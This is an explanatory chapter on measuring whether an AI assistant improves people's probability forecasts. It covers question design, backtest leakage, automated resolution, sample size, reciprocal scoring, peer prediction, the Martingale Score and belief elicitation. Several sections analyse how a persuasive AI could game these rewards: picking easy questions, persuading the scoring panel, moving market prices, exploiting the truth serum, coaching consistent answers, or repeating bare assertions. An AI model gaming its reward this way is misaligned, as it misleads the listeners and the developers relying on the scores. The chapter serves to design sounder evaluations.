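A scoring rule can't be applied without a known outcome, and much of what people argue about never has one. The developer therefore has to find questions that are relevant to what the AI tells people and whose answers will be known, preferably soon.

### What a scorable question contains

A scorable question needs criteria for what counts as a yes, a date, a source that will settle the answer, and a rule for cases the criteria don't cover. If the criteria are loose, people can disagree about the answer even after the event. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on Polymarket, where people bet on events, about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Trading passed $200 million. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO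 summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders couldn't agree whether that was a suit. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among the holders of a digital token, who settled on "No". Because of that vote, a listener who had given "Yes" a 90% probability would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.01, even if she had correctly predicted what Zelenskyy would wear.

Careful wording prevents only some of these disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from later events, such as conflicting reports or a late official confirmation. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance what to do when the criteria fail. The simplest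 rule is to annul the question and score nobody on it.

Suppose that the AI in the interest-rate conversation tells the listener that "the central bank has lost control of inflation". No date or source will settle that, but a developer could replace it with these questions:

1. Will the statistics office's first estimate of annual consumer price inflation for June 2027 be above 4.0%?
2. Will the central bank raise its main interest rate at any scheduled meeting between 1 January and 30 June 2027, according to its published decisions?
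3. In the bank's household survey for the second quarter of 2027, will the median household expect prices to rise by more than 4.0% over the following year?

If the source publishes nothing within 60 days of the date, the developer annuls the question.

The original claim was that the bank was to blame, but none of the three questions tests that. If an oil shock pushes inflation to 5%, the first question resolves yes even though the bank may have done everything right. The second is ambiguous evidence, because a rate rise could mean either that the bank is in control or that it is reacting too late. So an AI could improve the listener's forecasts on all three questions and still mislead her about who is responsible. The developer has to write the questions, because an AI that chose its own could choose easy ones.

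### Three supplies of questions

Questions can concern settled facts that the listener doesn't know, events in the coming months, or events years away.

| | Settled facts | Events within a year | Events years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | Weeks to months | Years or decades |
| Cost | Low, because the answer already exists | Writing each question and looking up its answer | The same, plus keeping records and checking sources for years |
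| Leakage of answers into training data | Almost certain | None if the event follows the conversation, serious if developers reuse old questions | None for now |
| Distance from what people argue about | Often large | Moderate | Often small |

Questions about settled facts are the easiest to use. It is acceptable in itself for the AI to have already seen the answers, since it is supposed to know facts such as what share of last year's electricity came from coal. But if the AI knows the answer, the right probability is 0 or 1, and making the listener certain of that answer always gives the best score. Training only on such questions would never penalize the AI for overselling, so it might well learn to make people certain and then do the same with forecasts.

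Questions that take years to resolve are often closest to what people care about, but they can't provide a training reward until their outcomes are known. In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war and AI. Three years later, only 38 had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

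That leaves events within a year as the main source of questions. Even a few months is a long time to wait for a training signal, so developers of AI forecasters often *backtest*, which means testing a model on past events as though they were still in the future. Backtesting hardly works with human listeners, who may remember what happened. It is more practical with a model as the listener, but the answers can leak in several ways.

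Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that knowing a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose a developer in 2025 reuses a question asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set and 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

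Search results can also leak information from after the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. *FutureSim* (2026), a simulation that replays past news to AI forecasters, had the same problem with Brave Search's date filter. It switched to a fixed archive of news articles, releasing each day's articles only when the simulation reached that day.

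The model may also remember the outcome from its training data, and a faint memory is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome, with weight *w* on the outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − *w* times the honest error. If *b* is the honest Brier score, the contaminated score is (1 − *w*)²*b*, and the model has gained

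*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *w*(2 − *w*)*b*

For example, an honest forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36 if the event happened. If the model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway towards 1, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, cutting the penalty by three quarters. If the model then passed its 0.7 on to a listener, the developer would wrongly conclude that the conversation was well informed.

The usual test for such contamination is to compare a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie found that this test doesn't work. They scored each of five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after that model's training data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. Models legitimately know more about events soon after their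 training ends, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from leakage. An auditor needs outside information, such as a comparable model known to be uncontaminated, or an exact cutoff date at which to look for a sudden jump in errors. The developer avoids this problem if listeners answer before the event happens.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

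Short-dated questions expire, so the developer needs a steady supply of them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that relies mostly on AI agents with web search. One agent reads a news article or company report and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another adds exact criteria, and further agents reject questions that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499, which covered the last months of 2025.

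In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion on those. A human expert then checked a random sample of 100 answers. Two were wrong, and two more were for questions the system should have annulled. From this check, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system gets 4.9% of questions wrong (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%). Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of its questions.

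The agents had most trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because such additions don't necessarily make the news. A developer can avoid many of these errors by preferring questions whose source publishes a figure or decision whatever the outcome, like the three about inflation.

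A faster method is to start with a known answer and write the question from it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a model turn 248,321 news articles into about 745,000 questions, each with an answer taken from its article. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Over 40% of the questions it selected revealed the answer in their own text. After repairs and further filtering, 52,183 were left. A model trained on the unrepaired questions became worse at forecasting. Questions made this way are also backtests, and they inherit the biases of the news. In another dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

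Resolvers can also be persuaded. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three inexpensive models resolved 1,189 market questions from the same search results. Their independent votes, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 83.4% of the time. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three achieved alone, because confidently wrong models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. A resolver should therefore never read the conversation it is helping to score. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, their answers were 97.9% accurate, so a developer could accept those and send the rest to people.

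Resolution errors also change what the scoring rule rewards. Suppose the resolver records the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, whichever way the event went. An event with true chance *p* then goes down as a yes with probability

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

and this becomes the best probability to state. With 5% errors, an AI that knows an event is 99% likely scores best by leaving the listener at 94%. With 17% errors, about the rate in Kota's independent vote, it would leave her at 82%. The score would then teach the AI to understate what it knows, most of all on near-certainties.

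### How many questions are enough

Suppose the AI improves its listeners' Brier scores by 0.02 on average, compared with a control group. The difference varies from question to question, say with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true average has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error is 0.2/√*n*, so the number of independent questions needed is

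*n* = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784

An improvement of 0.01 would require 3,136 questions. In the check by Bosse and colleagues, resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so 784 questions would take about 170 hours.

These numbers are in line with real comparisons. Bosse and colleagues tested whether an AI forecaster did better when it first broke each question into smaller ones. On 500 questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, breaking them down gave the better score in 94.4% of samples, short of the roughly 97.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level would require. If the true improvement is as large as the measured one, a study would need roughly 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of confirming it.

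Listeners are easier to find than independent events, but recruiting more of them only partly makes up for a shortage of questions, because everyone who answers the same question shares the same outcome. Suppose that half of the variance of 0.04 in the example comes from differences between questions and half from differences between listeners. With one listener per question, the developer needs 784 questions. With ten listeners per question, the developer needs about 430 questions, but also about 4,300 conversations. Even with unlimited listeners, the developer would need 392 questions.

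Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could settle many of those. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The average over the 784 questions is then only as precise as an average over about 413 independent ones.

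Correlation between the questions' outcomes also gives forecasters that gamble an advantage when a developer tries many AIs and keeps the one with the best score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster that treats one winner as certain scores worse on average, but is much more likely to get the best score.

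### Reciprocal scoring

When the answer won't be known in time, a developer can score listeners against something other than the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed scoring forecasters against other forecasters' predictions. The organizer recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its forecast is to try to find the truth too.

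In their model, a forecaster who says *f* has the utility

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*)

where θ is the true value, *m* is the other forecasters' average, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is an average of what she expects θ and *m* to be, weighted by α and π. If she thinks the others are unbiased, both expectations are the same and she reports her honest estimate.

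The scheme also has bad equilibria. If three forecasters win a prize only by agreeing on how many people pandemics will kill this century, they can all answer zero and win. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one forecaster is known to put effort into the forecast.

The researchers tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. In one group, the five most accurate people would each win $100. In another, the prizes went to those closest to a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third, winners were drawn by lot. On a scale where lower is more accurate, the median score was −0.53 for the people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for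 those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two groups wasn't significant. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people rewarded for accuracy did somewhat better than those rewarded for matching the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51.

The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try, at least over a few weeks. However, it tested people making their own forecasts, not an AI rewarded through a listener. An AI trained on this score alone has no α, so it would lead the listener to whatever probability it expected from the panel, including any bias it could predict.

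The AI could lower its penalty further by persuading the panel. Suppose the true chance is 0.6, an isolated panel says 0.6, and the AI has talked its listener up to 0.95. The penalty is (0.95 − 0.6)², or 0.1225. If the panel members have read the same arguments and also say 0.95, the penalty is zero. To prevent this, the panel would have to do its research without the AI or anything it has written, which is hard to guarantee for a widely used assistant.

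### What the persuasion tournament paid for

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about the years after 2030. It is also the closest human precedent for rewarding someone for improving other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, says the tournament's four stages were meant to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money was for arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what others would say.

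Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. It isn't clear which side should have changed its views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

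The reciprocal scores didn't settle the question either. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups the better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. But as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Many superforecasters had spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect how well someone knows the panel.

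### Market prices and peer prediction

A prediction-market contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The developer can score the listener's probability *f* against the price *q* as (*f* − *q*)², without waiting for the outcome. If the price equals the true chance, this score is the listener's expected Brier score minus *q*(1 − *q*), the part that no forecast can reduce. It doesn't vary with the luck of the outcome, so the developer needs fewer questions. Kota cites a comparison as evidence that prices are informative: over five US presidential elections, markets came closer than polls to the result 74% of the time.

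However, an AI can get a perfect score by repeating the market price to the listener. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd instead, which Zhang and Stadie calculate as the improvement in score over the crowd's forecast. If the crowd says 0.6 and the listener says 0.8, she gains 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. If she copies the crowd, her score is zero. But this method again requires waiting for the outcome. Scoring against next month's price is a compromise, but an AI with many listeners could then raise its score by persuading some of them to trade and so move the price, especially in a small market. Markets also cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency and sport.

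*Peer prediction* compares people's answers with one another, so it needs neither outcomes nor experts. In its simplest form, output agreement, two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this draws out the knowledge the two people share, so private knowledge goes unused. In choice-matching, a person picks an answer and predicts how others will answer. Her payment depends partly on how well people who picked the same answer predicted others' answers.

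The best-known version is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Everyone gives an answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The formula rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The theory is that people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how many others share it than people who don't. Each person should therefore expect the average prediction to be too low for her own opinion, which makes her honest answer the one she expects to pay best. There is some evidence that it works, since Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which it made people more honest in online surveys.

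None of this holds if an AI talks to all the respondents. Under output agreement, the AI can earn full marks by persuading everyone to assign 95% to any claim. It can exploit the truth serum with a common rhetorical trick, making a claim and adding that hardly anyone else believes it. If 60% of listeners accept the claim and all of them expect only 20% to do so, those who accept it earn log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and the others earn log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. The average is 0.38, whether or not the claim is true. Prelec's full score also penalizes wrong predictions about other people. At full weight, these penalties exactly cancel the average gain, whatever the listeners believe, so the AI's total is always zero and the AI can't learn from it.

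### The Martingale Score

Another approach looks only at how beliefs change. If someone reasons well, her present belief already includes everything she can foresee, so nobody should be able to predict from that belief alone which way she will move next. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure departures from it by fitting a straight line across many questions:

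later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + *M* × earlier belief + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If two listeners start at 0.2 and 0.8 and end at 0.1 and 0.9, each has moved 0.1 further in the direction she already leaned, and *M* is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If *M* is zero, the earlier belief doesn't predict the change.

He and colleagues applied the score, *M*, to six language models reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with *M* further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, but He and colleagues couldn't show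 this link for the papers. They studied models persuading themselves, so the results may not carry over to people in conversation.

The score has a loophole when used to reward a persuasive AI. An AI that raises every listener's belief by 0.15, regardless of what she thought before, gets a perfect *M* of zero because the whole shift goes into β₀. A developer could also penalize β₀, but an AI that argued for randomly chosen sides would still pass, as would one that never changed anybody's mind.

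An AI can also score badly when it makes people more accurate. Suppose half the listeners start at 0.1 and half at 0.9 on questions where the evidence supports 0.5. An AI that brings them to 0.3 and 0.7 has made everyone more accurate, yet *M* is −0.5, further from zero than in the example of the entrenched listeners. Changes in belief should be unpredictable in this sense only if the initial beliefs were well calibrated, and the beliefs of people who need an AI's help often aren't. The score is more useful for finding conversations that deserve a closer look, particularly those that push people further in the direction they already leaned.

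### Value judgments

Value judgments can't be scored for accuracy in this way. The Martingale Score can be computed for opinions from r/ChangeMyView, but it then measures only how predictably a view hardens. A panel, a market or a group of peers can show only what other people think. An AI can help someone forecast whether a rent cap will reduce the number of flats to let by 2028. If she also changes her mind about whether tenants' security is worth that reduction, that change makes her neither more nor less accurate.

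## Asking people for their probabilities before and after

Once a developer has a resolving question, someone has to ask the listener for her probability. The score depends on the number she reports, which may differ from what she believes. Random differences only add noise, but an AI trained on the score will learn to account for systematic ones.

### Round numbers, fifty-fifty and "likely"

People tend to round the probabilities they report. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied a large survey in which older Americans gave the percent chance of events such as living to 75. Asked for the chance that mutual funds would gain value over the next year, 25% of people said exactly 50, and fewer than 1% gave a number that wasn't a multiple of five. About half of the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle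 of the scale, while about 5% did the opposite.

Rounding to the nearest 10% adds little to the expected Brier score. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, they add 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, for a listener whose belief was accurate. But in each wave of the survey, 4% to 6% of respondents used only the numbers 0, 50 and 100. By the same calculation, their rounding would add 0.5²/12, or about 0.021, which is as large as the improvement an evaluator might hope to detect. Rounding also gives the AI less reason to be precise. If a listener rounds to the nearest 10%, the AI gets the same score whether she believes 76% or 84%.

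Giustinelli and colleagues treat each answer as a range, based on how much that person rounds when answering other questions. If someone who rounds to the nearest 10% says 30%, her belief could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. If the event then happens, her reported answer gets a Brier score of 0.49, but her actual belief could score anywhere from 0.42 to 0.56.

An answer of 50% is harder to interpret, because it may mean "I have no idea". Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found suspiciously many 50s when people could write in any probability for unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess disappeared when people chose from a printed scale of options. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a British study, suggests instead that an "average" risk may feel like 50%, or like the middle of a slider, to many people. But in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective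 Probability Questions*, Kleinjans and van Soest concluded that rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of the four survey questions they examined.

The difference matters for the improvement score. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and a listener says 50% before the conversation and 20% after it. The AI's expected credit is 0.09. If she would have said 30% when pressed for a real estimate before the conversation, the AI deserves only 0.01. One remedy is to ask people whether the number they just gave was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances, as *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) did with 1,020 people.

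Asking for words instead of numbers would be worse, because people use the same word for different probabilities. In 1951, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Official definitions also differ: the UN's climate panel uses "likely" for 66% to 100%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. Listeners can misread the AI's words in the same way. If it says "likely" about an event with an 80% chance, and half its listeners take that to mean 65% and half 95%, the misunderstanding adds 0.0225 to their expected Brier score. The AI can avoid this by stating a number, but then listeners may just repeat it.

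People may also repeat the AI's probability out of politeness. Suppose a listener privately believes 60% after an AI has argued for 80%, but she reports 80% because disagreeing feels rude or because she thinks the researchers want that answer. If 80% is right, the AI gets full credit for a belief she doesn't hold. Asking her on a separate page after the chat has closed and telling her that the AI won't see her answer both help, but they don't remove the pressure entirely, since she still knows what the study is about.

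### Paying the listener

Rewarding the AI for the listener's accuracy gives the listener no reason to report what she thinks, so the developer could also pay her using a proper scoring rule.

This works only if she cares about the average payment and not about the risk. Suppose the developer pays $8 times (1 − her Brier score), and she believes the event has an 80% chance of happening. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, a common model of risk aversion, she does best by reporting about 74%. That lowers her payment a little if the event happens and raises it by more if it doesn't.

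Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) gets around this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. In the simplest version, her chance of winning is 1 minus her Brier score. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so whatever her attitude to risk, she should want the highest overall chance. These are her chances if she believes 80%:

| She reports | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
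|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked for the chance that the urn was red, so the right answer was the number the students had just read. Each student did this ten times for a chance to win $8. The researchers truthfully told everyone that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what else they explained. Each condition had about 60 students.

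| What else students learned about the payment | Wrong answers, all questions | Wrong answers when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| How the procedure worked, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who knew exactly how the payment worked gave about twice as many wrong answers as those who didn't know these details. When the chance wasn't 50%, over half of their wrong answers lay between the right answer and 50%. In another group, students saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

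The table of chances suggests why, since reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs from 36% to 51%. Some students explained that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. To check that the incentives were responsible, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for any probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance, and their choices also leaned towards the pairs for reports nearer 50%.

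The pattern also appeared when students had to work out the probability from evidence. When the evidence pointed clearly away from 50%, 11.6% of students given the full payment details answered exactly 50%, against 2.9% of those not given them. In a separate experiment, students estimated their chances of having won an arithmetic contest. Among students without the payment details, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who had performed similarly. Among those with the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Giving people the payment details could similarly hide a real difference between an AI's listeners and a control group.

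Biased reports could also distort an AI's training. When the true chance was 20% or 80%, Danz and colleagues estimated that the informed students' reports moved about 29% of the way towards 50% on average. If all listeners did this, they would report 80% only when they believed 92%. An AI scored on their reports would therefore learn to oversell, even though the scoring rule was strictly proper.

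Online, paying for accuracy may not be worth the trouble at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with simply asking people, without any payment for accuracy. The rule took more time and effort and led to larger errors. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which payment for accuracy improved answers, so the evidence is mixed, but a flat fee looks like the sensible default. A developer who needs people to try harder can offer a prize, say that accurate answers give the best chance of winning it, and provide the formula on request. (When Danz and colleagues did this, only one of 60 students asked for it.)

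The developer shouldn't tie a listener's pay to the AI's reward, because a listener who earns more when that reward is higher has a reason to report whatever number the AI recommends.

### When to ask

| Design | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | How far each listener moved | The first answer may influence the second |
| After only, with a control group | The AI's average effect, free of any first answer | No measure of individual change, so it usually needs more people |
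| After every turn | Which replies moved her | Frequent interruptions and many earlier answers to stick to |
| Again weeks later | How much of the change lasted | News arrives, people drop out and some questions resolve |

A first answer can act as an anchor. A listener who has just typed 50% may be reluctant to type 80% ten minutes later, either because she adjusts too little from her old number or because she wants to seem consistent. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that repeated questions may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Asking only afterwards how much the conversation changed her mind is a poor substitute. Moore and colleagues note that such questions can be biased because people answer a different question, such as how strongly they hold their opinion now.

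The developer can measure the anchoring by asking a random half of the listeners for a first answer and comparing the two halves' final answers. Suppose the true chance is 80%, and listeners end at 65% if they gave a first answer and at 75% if they didn't. The first question then raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. The control group needs the same split, because the first question may also prompt people to think.

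Asking again later shows whether the AI changed a belief or only the next answer. If a listener partly relapses, she can lose less accuracy than the drop in her probability suggests. Suppose the true chance is 80% and she goes from 50% to 80%, then back to 60% three weeks later. She keeps only a third of the movement, but her expected Brier score is still 0.05 better than at the start, which is more than half of the original 0.09 improvement. The control group has to answer again too, since news may have changed everyone's probabilities.

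### Beliefs traced turn by turn

Between January and May 2026, Moore and colleagues collected 255 conversations, each between GPT-5 and a different American participant. Before the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise, and was allowed to lie. In the standard version, GPT-5 sent four messages, and participants rated the claim again after each message and at the end.

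GPT-5 moved people's ratings significantly more than conversations about unrelated topics did. This held whether people typed or spoke, and whether the claim was general or about a decision in their own lives. But the control group had only nine conversations, and the ratings measure agreement with opinions, so they can't be scored for accuracy.

The researchers used an algorithm to sort 84 conversations into two groups by the path the ratings took. In 44 of them, people hardly moved, ending 0.04 closer to GPT-5's side on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, people moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back, ending 0.44 closer. The average over all 84 is about 0.23, which describes neither group. The algorithm was told to find two groups, so it would have found two regardless, and Moore and colleagues say that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Still, the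 drift back is a reason not to score a listener in the middle of a conversation.

Human listeners are slow and expensive, so developers would like to replace them with models, including the surrogate readers that some have trained to imitate people's forecasts. Moore and colleagues tested three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model playing a listener. The second was the same kind of model with a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third kept explicit probabilities for those beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how beliefs depend on one another, and updated them after each message.

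Both prompted models were too easily persuaded by bare assertion. A script that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false, moved the ordinary model 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did, and the model with the map 0.098 further. It moved the Bayesian listener 0.069 less. How far the prompted models moved also depended on which side the persuader took. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the model with the map went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against. In a contest with five leading language models, the repeating script came second when the ordinary model was the listener, first with the model that had the map, and last with the Bayesian listener. An AI trained to persuade either of the prompted models could therefore learn to repeat itself instead of giving reasons.

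Whether the Bayesian listener behaves like a person is less certain. A language model acting as judge gave it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the other two simulators. But when the researchers started each simulator from real participants' beliefs, all three predicted people's final beliefs about equally well, with average errors from 0.143 to 0.145. The researchers also didn't test the repeating script on people, though it would be surprising if it worked.

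### Telling a belief from a copied number

If an AI says "80%" and the listener then reports 80%, she may have understood the argument or merely remembered the number. Her answers to related questions can help show which. Before and after each of the 84 conversations above, Moore and colleagues asked about several beliefs connected to the main claim. They needed the answers to set up their simulators, but a developer could use the same kind of survey to look for copied numbers.

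Suppose the listener says there is an 80% chance that the central bank will cut its rate. The developer then asks for the chance that the next inflation figure will be below 3%, and for the chance of a cut in each case. She says 60% for low inflation, 70% for a cut if inflation is low and 20% for a cut if it isn't. Together, these imply that the chance of a cut is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

Her 80% doesn't fit her related answers, which imply 50%. If they also implied 50% before the conversation, the AI has probably changed the number she reports without changing the beliefs behind it.

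Rounding can explain a gap smaller than her 30 points. If she rounded all three related answers to the nearest 10%, the chance they imply could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%, and her "80%" could stand for anything from 75% to 85%. A gap of up to 12.5 points is therefore no evidence of copying. Many people's answers are inconsistent even without an AI, so the developer has to compare the gaps after the conversation with those before it or in a control group.

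An AI could also coach a listener to give consistent numbers, so the related questions should be ones the AI has never seen or mentioned, and some should resolve separately. For example, the developer might ask whether the average mortgage rate will fall by the end of the quarter. If the AI's listeners beat the control group on the rate cut but not on mortgages, they may have learned one number and little else. Failing this check makes it riskier to assume that the AI has improved their judgment on anything else. The number can still be right and useful, though, and trusting a reliable adviser isn't irrational.

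### A protocol

1. Write the main question and at least three related ones, including one that resolves separately. Keep the related questions from the AI.
2. Assign people at random to talk to the AI or to spend the same time with a search engine. Within each group, ask a random half for their probabilities first.
3. Ask for "the chance, from 0% to 100%", on a scale with marked options, including fine ones near both ends. If someone answers 50%, ask whether that is an estimate or means "I don't know".
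4. Pay a flat fee. Tell people that it doesn't depend on agreeing with the AI and that the AI won't see their answers.
5. Close the chat, then ask the main question on a new page, without showing any earlier answer. Ask the related questions after it.
6. Score the probabilities people give at this point, and compare the two groups' scores. Use the first answers to measure anchoring, and the related ones to look for copied numbers.
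7. Ask both groups again three weeks later, if the question is still open.
8. Ask after every turn only in a separate study, to find out which replies move people.

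## Testing whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts

In several experiments, people consulted or argued with an AI before answering questions about the future. Few of these experiments scored anyone's probabilities, so most are only indirect evidence of what a listener score would show.

### The assistant trial

The most detailed of these tests took place on 21 November 2023. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 1,152 people recruited online to forecast the values of six quantities at the end of December. Everyone got $5. Prizes for the top scorers can tempt people to gamble on extreme answers, so the researchers picked three people at random from the ten most accurate forecasters and gave them $100 each.

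Each participant got one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, and had no internet access. The "superforecasting" assistant had instructions to reason as superforecasters do, starting from how often similar things had happened (the base rate) and stating its uncertainty. The biased assistant had instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to forecast. Participants had to send at least one message but could ignore the replies. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or never used their assistant, which left 991 participants.

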